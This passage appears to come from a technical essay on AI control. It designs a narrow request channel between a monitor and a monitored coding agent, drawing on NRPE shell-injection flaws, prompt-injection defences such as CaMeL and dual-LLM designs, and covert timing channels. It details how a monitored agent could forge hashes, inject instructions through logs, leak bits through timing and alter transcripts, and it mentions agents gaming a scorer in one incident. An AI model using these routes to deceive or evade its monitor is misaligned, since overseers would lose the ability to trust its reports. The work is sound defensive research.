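- **Whole argument string.** The file fixes only the program, and the server sends everything that follows it.

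Nagios describes static commands as secure because nobody can change what runs on the machine without changing the file on that machine. It calls the second method "more secure" than the third.

The index in the example message is considerably safer than NRPE's second method, though the two may look similar. An eight-bit index is always a number from 0 to 255, and the collector accepts only the values on its list. The index is in effect a shorter way to write a long list of codes, since "hash file 7" could be a code of its own. NRPE's second method restricts where the server's text goes in the command but does not make sure that the text is a number, so someone could send a command where NRPE expects "5".

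Requests in plain English would be even harder to control. The host would need a language model to interpret each one, and if the monitor repeated text from the agent, that text could act as a prompt injection against the model.

### How NRPE's arguments went wrong

NRPE disables arguments by default. Its security notes, *SECURITY.md*, warn that administrators should consider arguments "a security risk". To enable them, an administrator has to compile NRPE with a special option and then change the `dont_blame_nrpe` setting.

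The risk comes from the shell, the program that interprets command lines on many computers. NRPE inserts the server's arguments into a command line, and the shell gives certain characters special meaning. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts another. NRPE therefore discards any request that contains a forbidden character. This defence works only if the list of forbidden characters is complete, and it has failed more than once.

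One gap was the sequence `$()`, which makes the shell run whatever command is between the brackets. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2013-1362 Detail* describes how attackers might use it to run their own commands on versions before 2.14. The next gap was the newline character, which starts a new command. Rapid7, a security company, lists this flaw for version 2.15 and earlier, but notes that several parties dispute it. The vendor reportedly regarded newlines as "expected behavior", and the flaw affects only administrators who enabled arguments despite the warning. It still seems to have caused harm, as one user on Red Hat Bugzilla, a public bug tracker, reported having "a few systems compromised by this over the weekend".

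A later flaw came from the list of forbidden characters. By then NRPE forbade newlines, and its configuration file showed the default list so that administrators could extend it. The newline appeared there as `\n`, the usual way to write it. usd HeroLab's *usd-2020-0002 (CVE-2020-6581)* (2020) explains that NRPE read `\n` as two ordinary characters when it took the list from the file. An administrator who copied the default list and added an asterisk would therefore forbid the backslash and the letter n, and allow newlines again. Tobias Neitzel, who found the flaw, sent a newline followed by the command `id`, and the machine ran it.

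All of these attacks required arguments, so static commands would have prevented them. Arch Linux fixed the first two flaws by compiling NRPE without support for arguments, according to its *AVG-587 log* (2018). Static commands may have flaws of their own, but these cases suggest that the ability to send text caused most of the trouble.

A rewrite of NRPE called *nrpe ng* sends text more safely by passing arguments straight to the check program instead of inserting them into a command line. This prevents the attacks above, although the check program still has to handle whatever text it receives. The same method would be a reasonable fallback for a request channel if some request needed text.

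### A grammar small enough to check completely

NRPE's developers tried to list the dangerous inputs. Language-theoretic security, an approach that Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed around 2011, recommends defining the valid inputs instead. Designers write a formal grammar, a set of rules that determines exactly which messages are valid. The receiving program checks the whole message against the grammar before any other code uses it.

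Under this approach, the grammar should also be simple, because there are mathematical limits on what anyone can check about a complicated one. If a message can contain a program in a general-purpose language, no method can predict in every case what that program will do. Even much simpler formats cause difficulties when two pieces of software have to agree on which messages are valid. Context-free grammars can describe nested structures, such as brackets nested to any depth, but no algorithm can decide whether two such grammars accept the same messages in every case. Such an algorithm does exist for regular grammars, whose messages can be checked by a machine with a fixed amount of memory.

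The software that approves a message and the software that acts on it must interpret it the same way, because an attacker can exploit any difference. According to usd HeroLab's *usd-2020-0004* (2020), NRPE 3.2.1 rejected a request with arguments in its older message format but processed a similar request in its newer format as if it had no arguments. That difference looks fairly harmless, but a similar one in a request channel might let the broker approve "list processes" while the collector read the same message as "set the logging level".

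The example message avoids these difficulties because it has a fixed length and a finite number of valid forms. The receiver checks the length, the spare bits, the tag and the sequence number, then looks up the code and index in the table. The message has no nested parts. It also has no length field, which an attacker could falsify to make the receiver read too much data.

Engineers can also test all 4,096 combinations of code and index and confirm that the software accepts exactly 312. They can't try every possible tag, but the software only has to compare the tag with one correct value. The NRC recommends similarly thorough tests for the device that chooses between conflicting commands to the same pump or valve. These tests should cover every combination of inputs, and also every sequence of inputs if the device's response depends on past events.

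Sequences of requests quickly become too numerous to test. A sequence of two has about 17 million combinations of code and index, and a sequence of three has about 69 billion. The collector should therefore remember as little as possible about earlier requests. The logging level is an exception because it has to persist. It has only three settings, so the engineers can repeat the tests at each one.

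A complete check of the grammar shows that the collector will accept the right messages, but not that the hashing procedure works or that the monitor had a good reason to ask for a hash.

### Who can change the vocabulary, and when

The people responsible for the monitoring should control the vocabulary. Neither the monitor nor the agent should be able to change it. A monitor that could add entries would in effect have free text. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends a documented technical reason for any communication between safety systems, and designers could do the same for each code.

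Changes to the vocabulary should also wait until the next run. In DI&C-ISG-04, the NRC recommends that nobody be able to change a safety system's software while the system is operating. The protection should be a physical disconnection, such as a disconnected cable or a key switch that breaks the circuit, and the NRC does not accept one that relies on software. It does allow a workstation to change settings during operation through the shared memory. The logging level in the example is such a setting, but a new code or a new file on the list changes what the requests mean, so it should wait.

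One reason to wait before changing the list is that the agent could provoke the change. If it did something that no existing request covered, the operators might rush to add a new request, which would make a mistake more likely. The new request might also include text that the agent chose, such as the name of a file it had just created. Another reason is that the tests covered only the old list.

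The monitor and the collector could also end up with different lists. If the operators inserted a new file at position 3 but updated only the monitor's list, the test file would become number 8 for the monitor and remain number 7 for the collector. The monitor would then receive the hash of the wrong file and might conclude that the agent had changed the test. To prevent this without lengthening the message, both sides can include a hash of the entire vocabulary when they compute the tag. If their lists differ, the tags won't match and the collector will reject every request.

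If an agent runs for months, waiting until the next run to install the new list may take too long. The operators could instead pause the agent, install the list, repeat the tests and restart the agent. The NRC makes a similar exception when it allows outside equipment to send new instructions to a safety processor once all of the processor's safety functions are out of service.

### Requests that nobody foresaw

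The main objection to a fixed vocabulary is that investigators rarely know in advance what they will need to ask. Suppose the coding agent writes a script during the run and schedules it to start at midnight. The script isn't on the list of files, so the monitor cannot ask for its hash. No request code in the example returns a list of scheduled jobs either.

NRPE's users have complained about a similar loss of flexibility. In a mailing list message titled *Solaris nrpe package & "dont_blame_nrpe"*, Daniel MacKay (2007) quotes advice to write all arguments into the configuration file in advance, and replies, "Gosh darn that trade of convenience for security!" When the Linux distribution Debian later removed support for arguments, some checks stopped working on Ubuntu, which uses Debian's packages. Users reported the problem on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, under the title *Request contained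 command arguments*. A comment there then proposed restoring the feature, disabled by default, because some people evidently depended on it. Operators of a request channel would probably face the same pressure to loosen a list that was too short.

They can reduce this pressure by writing broad procedures. One code could make the collector list every file that has changed since the run began, with a hash of each, and another could return all scheduled jobs. Together these would reveal the midnight script, even though nobody knew about it when they wrote the list. The monitor would have no more freedom in what it sends, because it would still only pick a code from the list. However, the answers would be longer and contain more text that the agent chose.

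Another code could request a complete copy of the host's disk and memory, stored where the agent cannot reach it. People could examine the copy later with whatever tools they liked. This takes a lot of storage and does not give the monitor a quick answer, but it preserves evidence that the agent might otherwise delete.

If neither is enough, the monitor can tell its operators what it would have asked, through its normal reporting channel. The operators can inspect the host themselves, pause the run if the matter is urgent, and add the missing request to the next version of the list under one of the ten unassigned codes.

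An agent that knows the vocabulary may still hide things that no request covers. Operators should not count on the list staying secret, given how hard agents worked to learn about the scorer in the July 2026 incident. A monitor that could write its own requests would be harder to predict. This disadvantage of a fixed list matters most in a one-off test of a new kind of agent, when the people writing the list have little experience to draw on. But people are also more likely to be available to inspect the host then. With thousands of similar agents in daily use, nobody can inspect every host by hand, but operators can use the gaps they find in one run to improve the list for the next.

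## Keeping answers from carrying instructions

A request in the example format has only 312 valid forms, but an answer can run to thousands of words, and the agent may have written many of them. The answer may go to a language model, which reads it in the same prompt as its own instructions. An agent that manages to send its monitor a command will most likely do so in an answer.

Ordinary computer systems keep instructions separate from the data they act on. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) explains that AI agents lack this separation, because a document enters the model's context "with the same authority as the user's instruction". Computers can mark a region of memory as data so that the processor won't execute anything stored there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes defences against prompt injection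 as an attempt to do the same for language models, but does not consider them a reliable barrier. It recommends labelling untrusted data with its source and enforcing the rules in software outside the model. A monitor's exposure to injected instructions therefore depends largely on which parts of an answer a language model reads.

### Answers from the collector and answers from the model

In the coding example, the collector answers all five requests without using the agent's model. If the collector works correctly, a hash shows what the test file contained when the collector read it. The agent can still influence that answer by editing the file or restoring the original before the collector reads it. If the agent has taken over the collector, the hash is not evidence of what the file contained.

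Designers could also let the monitor question the model directly, for instance about why it edited a test file. The reply proves only that the model produced that text. It might contradict the logs, which would give the monitor something to investigate, but the model chooses every word of it, and the question reveals what the monitor has noticed.

A log segment falls in between. The collector copies the records directly, which establishes where they came from, but the agent wrote part of their content. If the collector works correctly, a comment it copied really is in the log, but the comment may still be false.

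### The path of an answer

The collector sends its answer over the existing telemetry link as another type of record, so the monitor's side needs no new incoming connection. Because requests travel by a separate path, the link can still be a data diode. Each answer includes the sequence number of its request.

Software on the monitor's side keeps a list of open requests, with the code, index and deadline of each. When an answer arrives, the software looks for an open request with the same number, accepts the answer and closes the entry. It discards and logs anything else, such as a second answer or an answer to a request that the monitor never sent. Otherwise, a hijacked collector could send text at any time and pass it off as something the monitor had asked for. If the deadline passes, the software records that no answer came. (The delay can itself be a signal, which needs separate limits.)

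The software then checks that the answer has the length and type required for its request code. Code 2 requires exactly 32 bytes, code 5 requires a single fixed value, and code 1 allows at most 64 KB of log text. If an answer breaks its rule, the software should reject it rather than try to repair it. The error message should contain only a number identifying the fault. If it quoted the faulty text, the agent could get a sentence into the monitor's prompt by making an answer fail.

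In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) use a small Python program for a similar check. It confirms that the data has the agreed structure, removes web addresses and invisible characters from text, and limits the text's length. But such a check cannot make free text safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a valid input may contain adversarial instructions.

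The software stores each accepted answer as data, under an identifier and a label for its source. It might send the monitor's model only a notice that answer 500 has arrived and contains log text. Ordinary programs can search the text or compare it with other records without putting any of it into a prompt.

### What different answers can hold

The types of answer differ enormously in how much an agent could write in them:

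| Answer | Size in bits | Room for the agent's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | None |
| Choice from a list of 16 | 4 | None, because people wrote every option |
| 32-byte hash | 256 | Up to 32 characters, if the agent controls the collector |
| 64 KB log segment | 524,288 | About 65,000 characters |

A hijacked collector could send 32 characters of text in place of the hash, and the length check would accept them. The agent also has some control over a genuine hash. Any small change to a file produces a new, unpredictable hash, so the agent can try variants of the file until the first few bits are the ones it wants. Fixing *k* bits takes about 2ᵏ attempts. Fixing 32 bits, enough for four characters, takes about four billion, which a fast computer can manage.

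Designers can avoid both problems by having ordinary software compare the hash with the expected value. The software then reports to the monitor's model only whether the two match. Software can also simplify a process list by replacing each familiar program's name with a number and every other name with "unknown".

A log segment is much harder to reduce. In one test, Jacob and colleagues used an injected instruction of about 250 characters, which worked on an undefended coding agent 94.3% of the time. A 64 KB segment could hold more than 250 copies of that instruction.

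### Separating the model that reads from the model that decides

Some text can only be understood by a language model. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, a design known as the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model makes plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model can store a result, such as an email address, under a name like `$VAR$`. The privileged model can then have ordinary software send a message to `$VAR$` without seeing the address. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes this pattern among six ways to limit what untrusted text can do.

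This works when the privileged model doesn't need to know what the text says. A monitor could use it to attach a log segment to a report for a person to read. But it fails when the next step depends on the text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent whose privileged model received nothing from the bug reports it was supposed to act on. No attack succeeded, but the agent didn't fix any bugs.

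Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model pass on a little more: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. They tried this on three agents. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model turned each product review into two numbers, for how much the review supported the product and how relevant it was. For an agent that scheduled meetings by email, it passed on time slots from a fixed list. For a coding agent, it read the bug report and sent only the faulty file's number and the faulty line numbers.

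No attack succeeded against any of the three agents. The first two worked as well as before, but the coding agent fixed far fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the written explanations in the bug reports.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. The software tags each value with rules for how the program may use it, and checks the tags before every tool call. Jacob and colleagues note that the quarantined model cannot report unexpected problems to the privileged one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

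A monitor could use a fixed program like this for routine checks, such as hashing the test file and listing processes if the hash has changed. It would be less suitable for an open-ended investigation, where each question depends on the last answer.

Hu and colleagues allow free-text hints but limit each one to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. An Explore Agent reads everything and sends the hints to a Safe Agent, the only agent that can act. The Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it only has to supply what is missing. A separate prompt-injection detector can block any hint.

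The table compares these designs with undefended agents. AgentDojo is a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious text in the tool outputs.

| Design and test | Tasks completed, undefended → defended | Successful attacks, undefended → defended | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted types, shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% | Jacob and colleagues |
| Restricted types, meetings | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% | Jacob and colleagues |
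| Restricted types, bug fixing | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% | Jacob and colleagues |
| No communication, bug fixing | 61.2% → 0% | 97% → 0% | Hu and colleagues |
| 100-character hints, bug fixing | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97% → 0% | Hu and colleagues |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0% | Hu and colleagues |
| 200-character hints, AgentDojo | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% | Hu and colleagues |

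The two groups used different models and selections of bugs, which may partly explain the gap between restricted types and short hints. Hu and colleagues also gave CaMeL fewer retries than usual to save computing time. They report that it originally completed about 35% of tasks. The average for short hints on AgentDojo doesn't show the drop from 90.5% to 66.7% on the messaging tasks.

These figures all come from attacks that did not adapt to the defence, but Hu and colleagues also tried one that did. They used a language model to write malicious hints and improve them over 100 rounds of feedback. Then they planted an instruction in the bug report that made the Explore Agent copy such a hint word for word every time. In 232 full runs, malicious hints got past the detector in 57, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all runs. When Hu and colleagues repeated those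 11 runs five times each, no attack succeeded, so chance played a large part. Some attacks could still succeed by chance if a monitor reads thousands of answers.

Hu and colleagues also varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints let more attacks through but also helped the agent complete more tasks, although the researchers measured this benefit on only twenty tasks. With limits of 50 and 100 characters, the two agents together cost about twice as much to run as one.

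### Using a quarantined reader in a monitor

A monitor could use the same approach with a quarantined reader, a separate language model that reads a log segment and fills in a form. The form might record whether any command changed a listed file (yes, no or unclear), which of sixteen kinds of event the segment shows, and which of the segment's sixty records matters most. The monitor's main model receives only the form. In the noninterference terms used earlier, the form is the declared function *f*, and the agent can influence the main model's requests only through the form's values.

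Dongol states what such a form has to achieve. Let σ be the step that cleans a piece of untrusted text *v* before the main model sees it, and let parse give the instruction that the main model would find in a text, or ⊥ if it finds none. The condition is:

parse(σ(*v*)) = ⊥ for every *v*

If this holds, the main model behaves exactly like one that never obeys untrusted text. Dongol suggests a typed interface as one way to meet the condition, but notes that the condition also depends on the model, since cleaning the values would not help a model that treated every value as an instruction. Designers should also limit the range and number of any numeric values, because a long list of numbers can spell out a sentence in character codes, which a capable model may be able to read.

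The published results probably make this approach look safer than it would be for a monitor. Both coding designs protect the privileged model from the bug report but let it read the repository. In the coding example, the agent edits that repository, so a monitor that followed a hint and opened the file would read the agent's text. Some protections also rely on several independent authors. The shopping agent takes the median of many reviews, so a few malicious ones have little effect, but a coding agent may have written part of every log segment.

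The reader should also know as little as possible about the monitor's suspicions. It would be a mistake for a monitor to follow Jacob and colleagues, who place no restrictions on what the quarantined model may learn, because it cannot act. Dongol describes a program that sends either 1 or 0, depending on a quarantined model's answer. Neither message is secret, so both pass a CaMeL-style check in its normal mode. But if an injection makes the answer depend on private notes, the choice between 1 and 0 reveals something about them. (CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this.) Similarly, if a hijacked reader knew what the monitor suspected, it could fill in the form so that the next request revealed those suspicions to the agent.

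*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a better design, which starts each untrusted agent with an empty context and gives it only the data that the trusted agent explicitly passes on. Similarly, using a new reader for each log segment would prevent text in one segment from affecting how the next is read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language in which designers can clear or copy a model's conversation and the software tracks labels on every value. A machine-checked proof shows that untrusted inputs cannot influence trusted results, but it does not account for whether a program finishes, so it does not cover messages sent by failing to finish.

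### Short lists and the low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make a more general argument for short answers. They consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. Designers might draw up this list by estimating *K*, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allowing only shorter messages. In the extreme case, the oracle can only say yes or no.

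This argument is attractive because it does not depend on how clever the oracle is. Even a brilliant manipulator needs a message that can manipulate, and the list may not contain one. But nobody knows *K*. In tests by Hu and colleagues, hints of at most 100 characters, sent once or several times, occasionally misled a capable model.

Several safe answers can also add up to a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of designers who trust any message of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer. If they get 5 bits from each of two oracles, each oracle may supply half of a harmful message. A single oracle could do the same over two questions if it optimized for later consequences. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle optimize only its reward for the next answer. A coding agent that works towards a goal for hours may not meet this condition. By choosing which of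 the fifty listed files to edit, it could write a 50-bit pattern into the hash results, enough for about six characters. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise verifying each answer independently before asking the next question.

Freedom of phrasing also creates a risk of self-fulfilling predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may phrase an answer so that giving it makes the prediction come true. A monitored agent could also make its prediction come true through its own actions. For example, it might try to get the monitor to lower the logging level by warning that detailed logging will soon fill the disk, and then filling the disk itself. A collector that reported only the free disk space would leave out the warning, though the agent could still change the number.

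### Valid answers that are false

An answer can pass every check and still be false. If the agent controls the collector, it can report a matching hash for a test file that it has rewritten. That answer is only one bit, but it may decide whether the run continues. A quarantined reader can fail in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches for invoices and uses a separate model to decide whether each file is one. Text in a malicious file can no longer instruct the agent, but it can still cause the model to classify the file as an invoice. In a monitor, text in a log segment could similarly cause the reader to answer "no" when asked whether a command changed the test file, even though it did.

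Text can have this effect without containing an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an AI reviewer that reads a paper containing the claim that it is "widely regarded by leading experts as the best work in this field". The claim contains no instruction, but it makes the review too favourable. An agent could similarly describe a rewritten test in its logs as a routine correction. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that restricting data types does not stop deception.

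The remedy is to compare answers with records that the monitored system cannot alter. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the software running that machine can copy its disk from outside, and another program can hash the test file in the copy. A false answer from the collector would not match that hash. Similarly, if the process list shows nothing using the network while a switch outside the host counts heavy traffic from it, the list is incomplete.

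The agent also can't alter telemetry that the monitor has already stored, though that telemetry may have been false when it arrived. The agents that altered their transcripts in July 2026 did so before anyone saved them. Comparing a new answer with old telemetry therefore tests only whether the two are consistent. If record 4,231 shows a background program starting and no later record shows it ending, the program should appear in the process list. A deceptive agent has to keep its answers consistent with the earlier records, which gets harder as they accumulate.

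Two reports from the same collector do not count as independent, since an agent that controls the collector can falsify both. Outside records also have gaps. A network switch, for example, can record the destination and volume of encrypted traffic but not its contents. Accurate reports can also disagree because a program started or stopped between two readings. The comparison therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an agent may be able to hide brief activity within that tolerance.

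Ordinary software should compare the records and report one of three results: they agree, they disagree, or no outside record exists. The monitor should not treat a missing outside record as agreement. A sensible rule would let an answer raise suspicion by itself but lower it only when an outside record supports the answer. An agent could then still cause false alarms with its answers, but it could not end an investigation with them alone. If an important disagreement remains after a second reading, operators have good reason to apply Lu's stopping rule, because they can no longer trust what the collector reports.

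## Limits on the rate and size of messages

Although a single request from the fixed vocabulary can't contain a sentence, a long enough series of requests can spell one out, so designers can also limit the rate and size of messages. If separate software enforces these limits, they still apply when an agent has taken over the monitor's language model.

### Counting the bits

Suppose the channel has T time slots, and the monitor sends exactly one of K possible messages in each. There are K ways to fill the first slot, K² ways to fill the first two and Kᵀ ways to fill them all. Someone who reads the whole series can tell apart at most Kᵀ cases, so the requests carry at most:

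log₂(Kᵀ) = T log₂ K bits

No clever code can beat this bound, because it already counts every series that could occur.

The code and index in the example message take up 12 bits. At one message an hour, the channel carries at most 288 bits a day, enough for 36 characters of text. If software on the monitor's side lets through only the 312 valid combinations, each message carries at most about 8.3 bits, and the limit falls to about 199 bits a day. With the same filter, a channel that allows one message a minute can carry nearly 12,000 bits a day.

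The same calculation applies to answers. One 64 KB log segment an hour comes to about 12.6 million bits a day. But if a quarantined reader converts each segment into the form described earlier, the main model receives one of three values for a changed file, one of sixteen kinds of event and one of sixty record numbers. That makes 2,880 combinations, or about 11.5 bits per segment and 276 bits a day.

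The bound assumes that the monitor cannot choose when to send. If it could pick any second within the hour, the timing would carry another log₂ 3,600 bits, or about 11.8, almost as much as the code and index. A hijacked monitor that can skip a slot can also use silence as one more message, so software that the monitor cannot stop should fill every empty slot with code 0.

### Slots, buckets and budgets

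Engineers have several standard ways to limit a rate, and they differ in how much the timing gives away:

- **Fixed slots.** A timer goes off at set times. The software sends the oldest waiting request, or code 0 if there is none.
- **Token bucket.** The bucket starts with five tokens, say, gains one an hour and never holds more than five. Each request uses up one token. It leaves at once if a token is available and otherwise waits for the next one. This allows at most 29 requests in a day.
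- **Total budget.** A counter starts at 24, for example, and falls by one with each request. At zero the software sends nothing more until the next day, or until the end of the run.

Only fixed slots remove the timing information. With a token bucket or a budget, a request leaves when the monitor decides to send it, and anyone watching the host's network connection can note the time.

A budget works better combined with slots. Suppose the channel has a slot every minute, but only 24 of the day's 1,440 messages may be anything other than code 0. The choice of which 24 slots to use carries about 172 bits and the requests themselves carry about 199, or 371 in total. The table compares this with the other limits, using the 312 valid messages.

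| Limit | Most bits in a day | Longest wait for a single request |
|---|---|---|
| One slot an hour | 199 | One hour |
| One slot a minute | 11,931 | One minute |
| One slot a minute, 24 real requests a day | 371 | One minute, until the budget runs out |
| Token bucket, observer times requests to the second | 613 | None, until the bucket is empty |
| Token bucket, observer times requests to the millisecond | 902 | None, until the bucket is empty |

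Combining slots with a budget cuts the longest wait from an hour to a minute, with less than twice as many bits. But an agent can use up the budget by provoking requests. The last two rows also show that a token bucket is hard to analyse because the answer depends on how good the observer's clock is.

### Why acknowledgements leak

Many protocols need acknowledgements, short replies that confirm that something arrived. An acknowledgement always has the same content, but its sender can still convey information by choosing when to send it, just as the sender of a request or an answer can.

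The US Naval Research Laboratory studied this problem in the 1990s for military computers. In its standard case, a system with less sensitive data, called Low, sends messages to a system with more sensitive data, called High. Nothing secret may travel back, but Low needs acknowledgements to determine when to resend a message and when it can safely delete its copy. If someone has planted a malicious program on each side, the one on High can use the acknowledgements as a covert timing channel, sending them after a short delay to signal 0 and after a long delay to signal 1.

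The capacity of such a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information. Let the short delay be τ and the long one 2τ, with no noise, and let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly time t to send. Every message ends either in a 0, which took τ, or in a 1, which took 2τ. Therefore:

N(t) = N(t − τ) + N(t − 2τ)

If t increases in steps of τ, this gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers. Each one is eventually about (1 + √5)/2, or 1.618, times the one before. N(t) therefore grows like 1.618 to the power t/τ, and dividing its logarithm by t gives the capacity:

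C = (1/τ) log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69/τ

A sender that uses 0 and 1 equally often achieves only 0.67/τ, because each symbol takes 1.5τ on average. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues calculate in *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols* that the sender must send 0, the quicker symbol, about 61.8% of the time to reach the full capacity. Adding more symbols, with delays of 3τ, 4τ and so on, raises the capacity towards 1/τ but never above it.

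*A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) uses delays of one and two milliseconds as its example. With those delays, the channel can carry about 694 bits per second, enough to send a 128-bit encryption key in under a fifth of a second. If the delays are one and two hours, the capacity falls to 0.69 bits an hour, or about 17 bits a day, and the same key takes more than a week.

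Real channels are noisier. Ogurtsov and colleagues tried the trick on an ordinary gateway that stored messages and passed them on. The network software often confirmed several packets at once, which hid about three quarters of the long delays. They estimated that about 33 bits per second still got through.

### The Pump

The simplest remedy is to send every acknowledgement after the same fixed delay. Kang and colleagues object that the delay would have to allow for the slowest case, which would hold up all the other messages. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a faster device that sits between the two systems. It has three parts, which handle a message in turn:

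1. The trusted low buffer receives a message from Low. If the communication buffer has room, it stores the message there and sends Low an acknowledgement.
2. The communication buffer holds up to n messages in order of arrival.
3. The trusted high buffer passes the oldest message to High, and deletes it from the communication buffer once High has acknowledged it.

The Pump itself acknowledges Low's messages, so the timing of an acknowledgement doesn't depend on when High responds as long as the communication buffer has room. When that buffer is full, the trusted low buffer has to wait until High takes a message, and information leaks because Low can measure the wait. Two malicious programs can cause this on purpose. The one on High stops accepting messages until the communication buffer fills, then controls the timing of every acknowledgement that Low receives.

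The Pump counters this by adding a random delay to each acknowledgement. It keeps a moving average, H, of the last m times that High took to respond. It then sets the average of the added delay to:

H − O − qs

Here O is the fixed time needed to handle a message, q is the probability that the buffer is full, and s is the average extra wait when it is. With this choice, Low waits on average about as long as High takes to respond. Low therefore sends no faster than High can receive, and the buffer seldom fills. If High slows down to send a signal, the moving average rises and later acknowledgements also take longer.

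Kang and Moskowitz drew the delays from an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If the random delays could never exceed ten seconds, High could send an unambiguous signal by causing a delay of eleven.

They then considered how the two malicious programs might respond. High could reply quickly m times to lower the average, stop until the buffer fills, and then send one symbol. That takes at least (2m + 1)τ per symbol, or about a fifth of a second if m is 100 and τ is one millisecond. High could instead keep the buffer full and send symbols one after another, but the average would stay high and every symbol would be slow. Or it could ignore the buffer and signal by shifting the average. From these cases, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at 1/(nO), compared with 1/O without the random delays. With a buffer of 100 messages and an overhead of one millisecond, the delays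 would reduce the capacity from 1,000 bits per second to 10.

The argument for that bound is incomplete. For the attack on the moving average, Kang and Moskowitz say only that they "feel" the bound is still valid. Ogurtsov and colleagues point out that other attacks, or combinations of these three, might do better. They also note that the moving average, a number with many digits, influences every acknowledgement that Low receives from the Pump. When they deliberately averaged over only 30 packets and used about 100 packets for each covert bit, the signal was easy to see on a graph.

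Researchers also disagree about how much the Pump's delays affect honest users. Kang and Moskowitz expected almost no loss of speed, because Low would have to wait for a slow High anyway. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) counts the delays as a penalty for honest users. Ogurtsov and colleagues found the Pump 10% to 12% slower than the ordinary gateway, but they measured this while a covert signal was running, so their result doesn't settle the disagreement.

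### Firmer bounds

*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) later analyzed the Pump more rigorously, treating it in certain situations as a communication system with feedback. It derives an upper limit on capacity from directed information, a measure of how much one series of events influences another as both unfold. It also constructs a method of sending data through the Pump that works at a rate above zero if the random delays have a maximum, so two programs can eventually pass any amount of data. Otherwise, the rate is zero and only a finite number of bits get through.

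In theory, the exponential distribution belongs to the second case. But Kang and Moskowitz acknowledged that a working Pump would eventually have to cut off very long delays, since otherwise Low might wait indefinitely. A real Pump therefore probably belongs to the first case, in which the leak is slow but has no overall limit.

Ogurtsov and colleagues took a more direct approach with their Quantized Pump. Its high side passes exactly one bit to its low side at a set interval, such as every ten seconds. A 1 might mean "acknowledge a little faster" and a 0 "a little slower". Because nothing else passes between the two sides, the covert channel carries exactly one bit per interval, whatever the attackers try. (This assumes that the two sides don't also affect each other by sharing a processor or other hardware.)

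The Quantized Pump needs a larger buffer than the original, because the low side reacts slowly when High stops accepting messages. If Low sends at most L bytes per second, each bit changes the rate by R, and the interval is D seconds, the buffer needs at most ½(L/R + 1)LD bytes. At 100 KB per second, with steps of 10 KB per second and an interval of ten seconds, this maximum is 5.5 MB. In tests with a covert signal present, the Quantized Pump was slightly faster than the original.

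For a request channel, the Quantized Pump's method matters more than its speed. Its designers first decided how many bits could cross, then looked for the best way to use them. Fixed slots and a fixed vocabulary likewise limit in advance how many bits requests can carry.

### Acknowledgements in both directions

The monitor may need to acknowledge telemetry, as He and Yu's design requires, and a request channel could carry the acknowledgements. The monitor would then be High, the monitored host would be Low, and the secret would be the monitor's suspicions. If the monitor acknowledged each batch only after its language model had processed it, acknowledgements for puzzling batches would take longer, and an agent that could see the delays would learn which batches were puzzling.

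Receiving software should therefore acknowledge a batch as soon as it has stored the batch, before the model reads it. A Pump would suit a busy connection where the storage might fill up. With hourly requests, a simpler method is to add one bit to each message, showing whether everything sent before the previous slot has arrived. This adds at most 24 bits a day, but the collector has to keep one to two hours of records, or longer if some are missing.

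In the other direction, the collector may acknowledge requests, although the answer itself can serve as the acknowledgement. Here the agent might signal through delays that the monitor might notice. A Pump on the monitored host would be little use, since an agent that took over the host could change the delays, so the software that evens out the timing has to run on the monitor's side.

That software can hold every answer until a fixed time after the request. If it passes each answer on after sixty seconds, the monitor can't tell whether a hash took one second or nine. An answer that misses the deadline counts as missing, so the agent can send at most one bit per request through timing.

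Ogurtsov and colleagues describe a stricter device of this kind, called a capacitor, which David Goldschlag proposed in 1996. It sends Low an acknowledgement at a preset time if High has confirmed the message by then. If not, it shuts down all communication until a person resets it. An attacker can therefore use a missed deadline as a signal only once per reset. But an ordinary crash would also cut the monitor off, possibly when it badly needs an answer.

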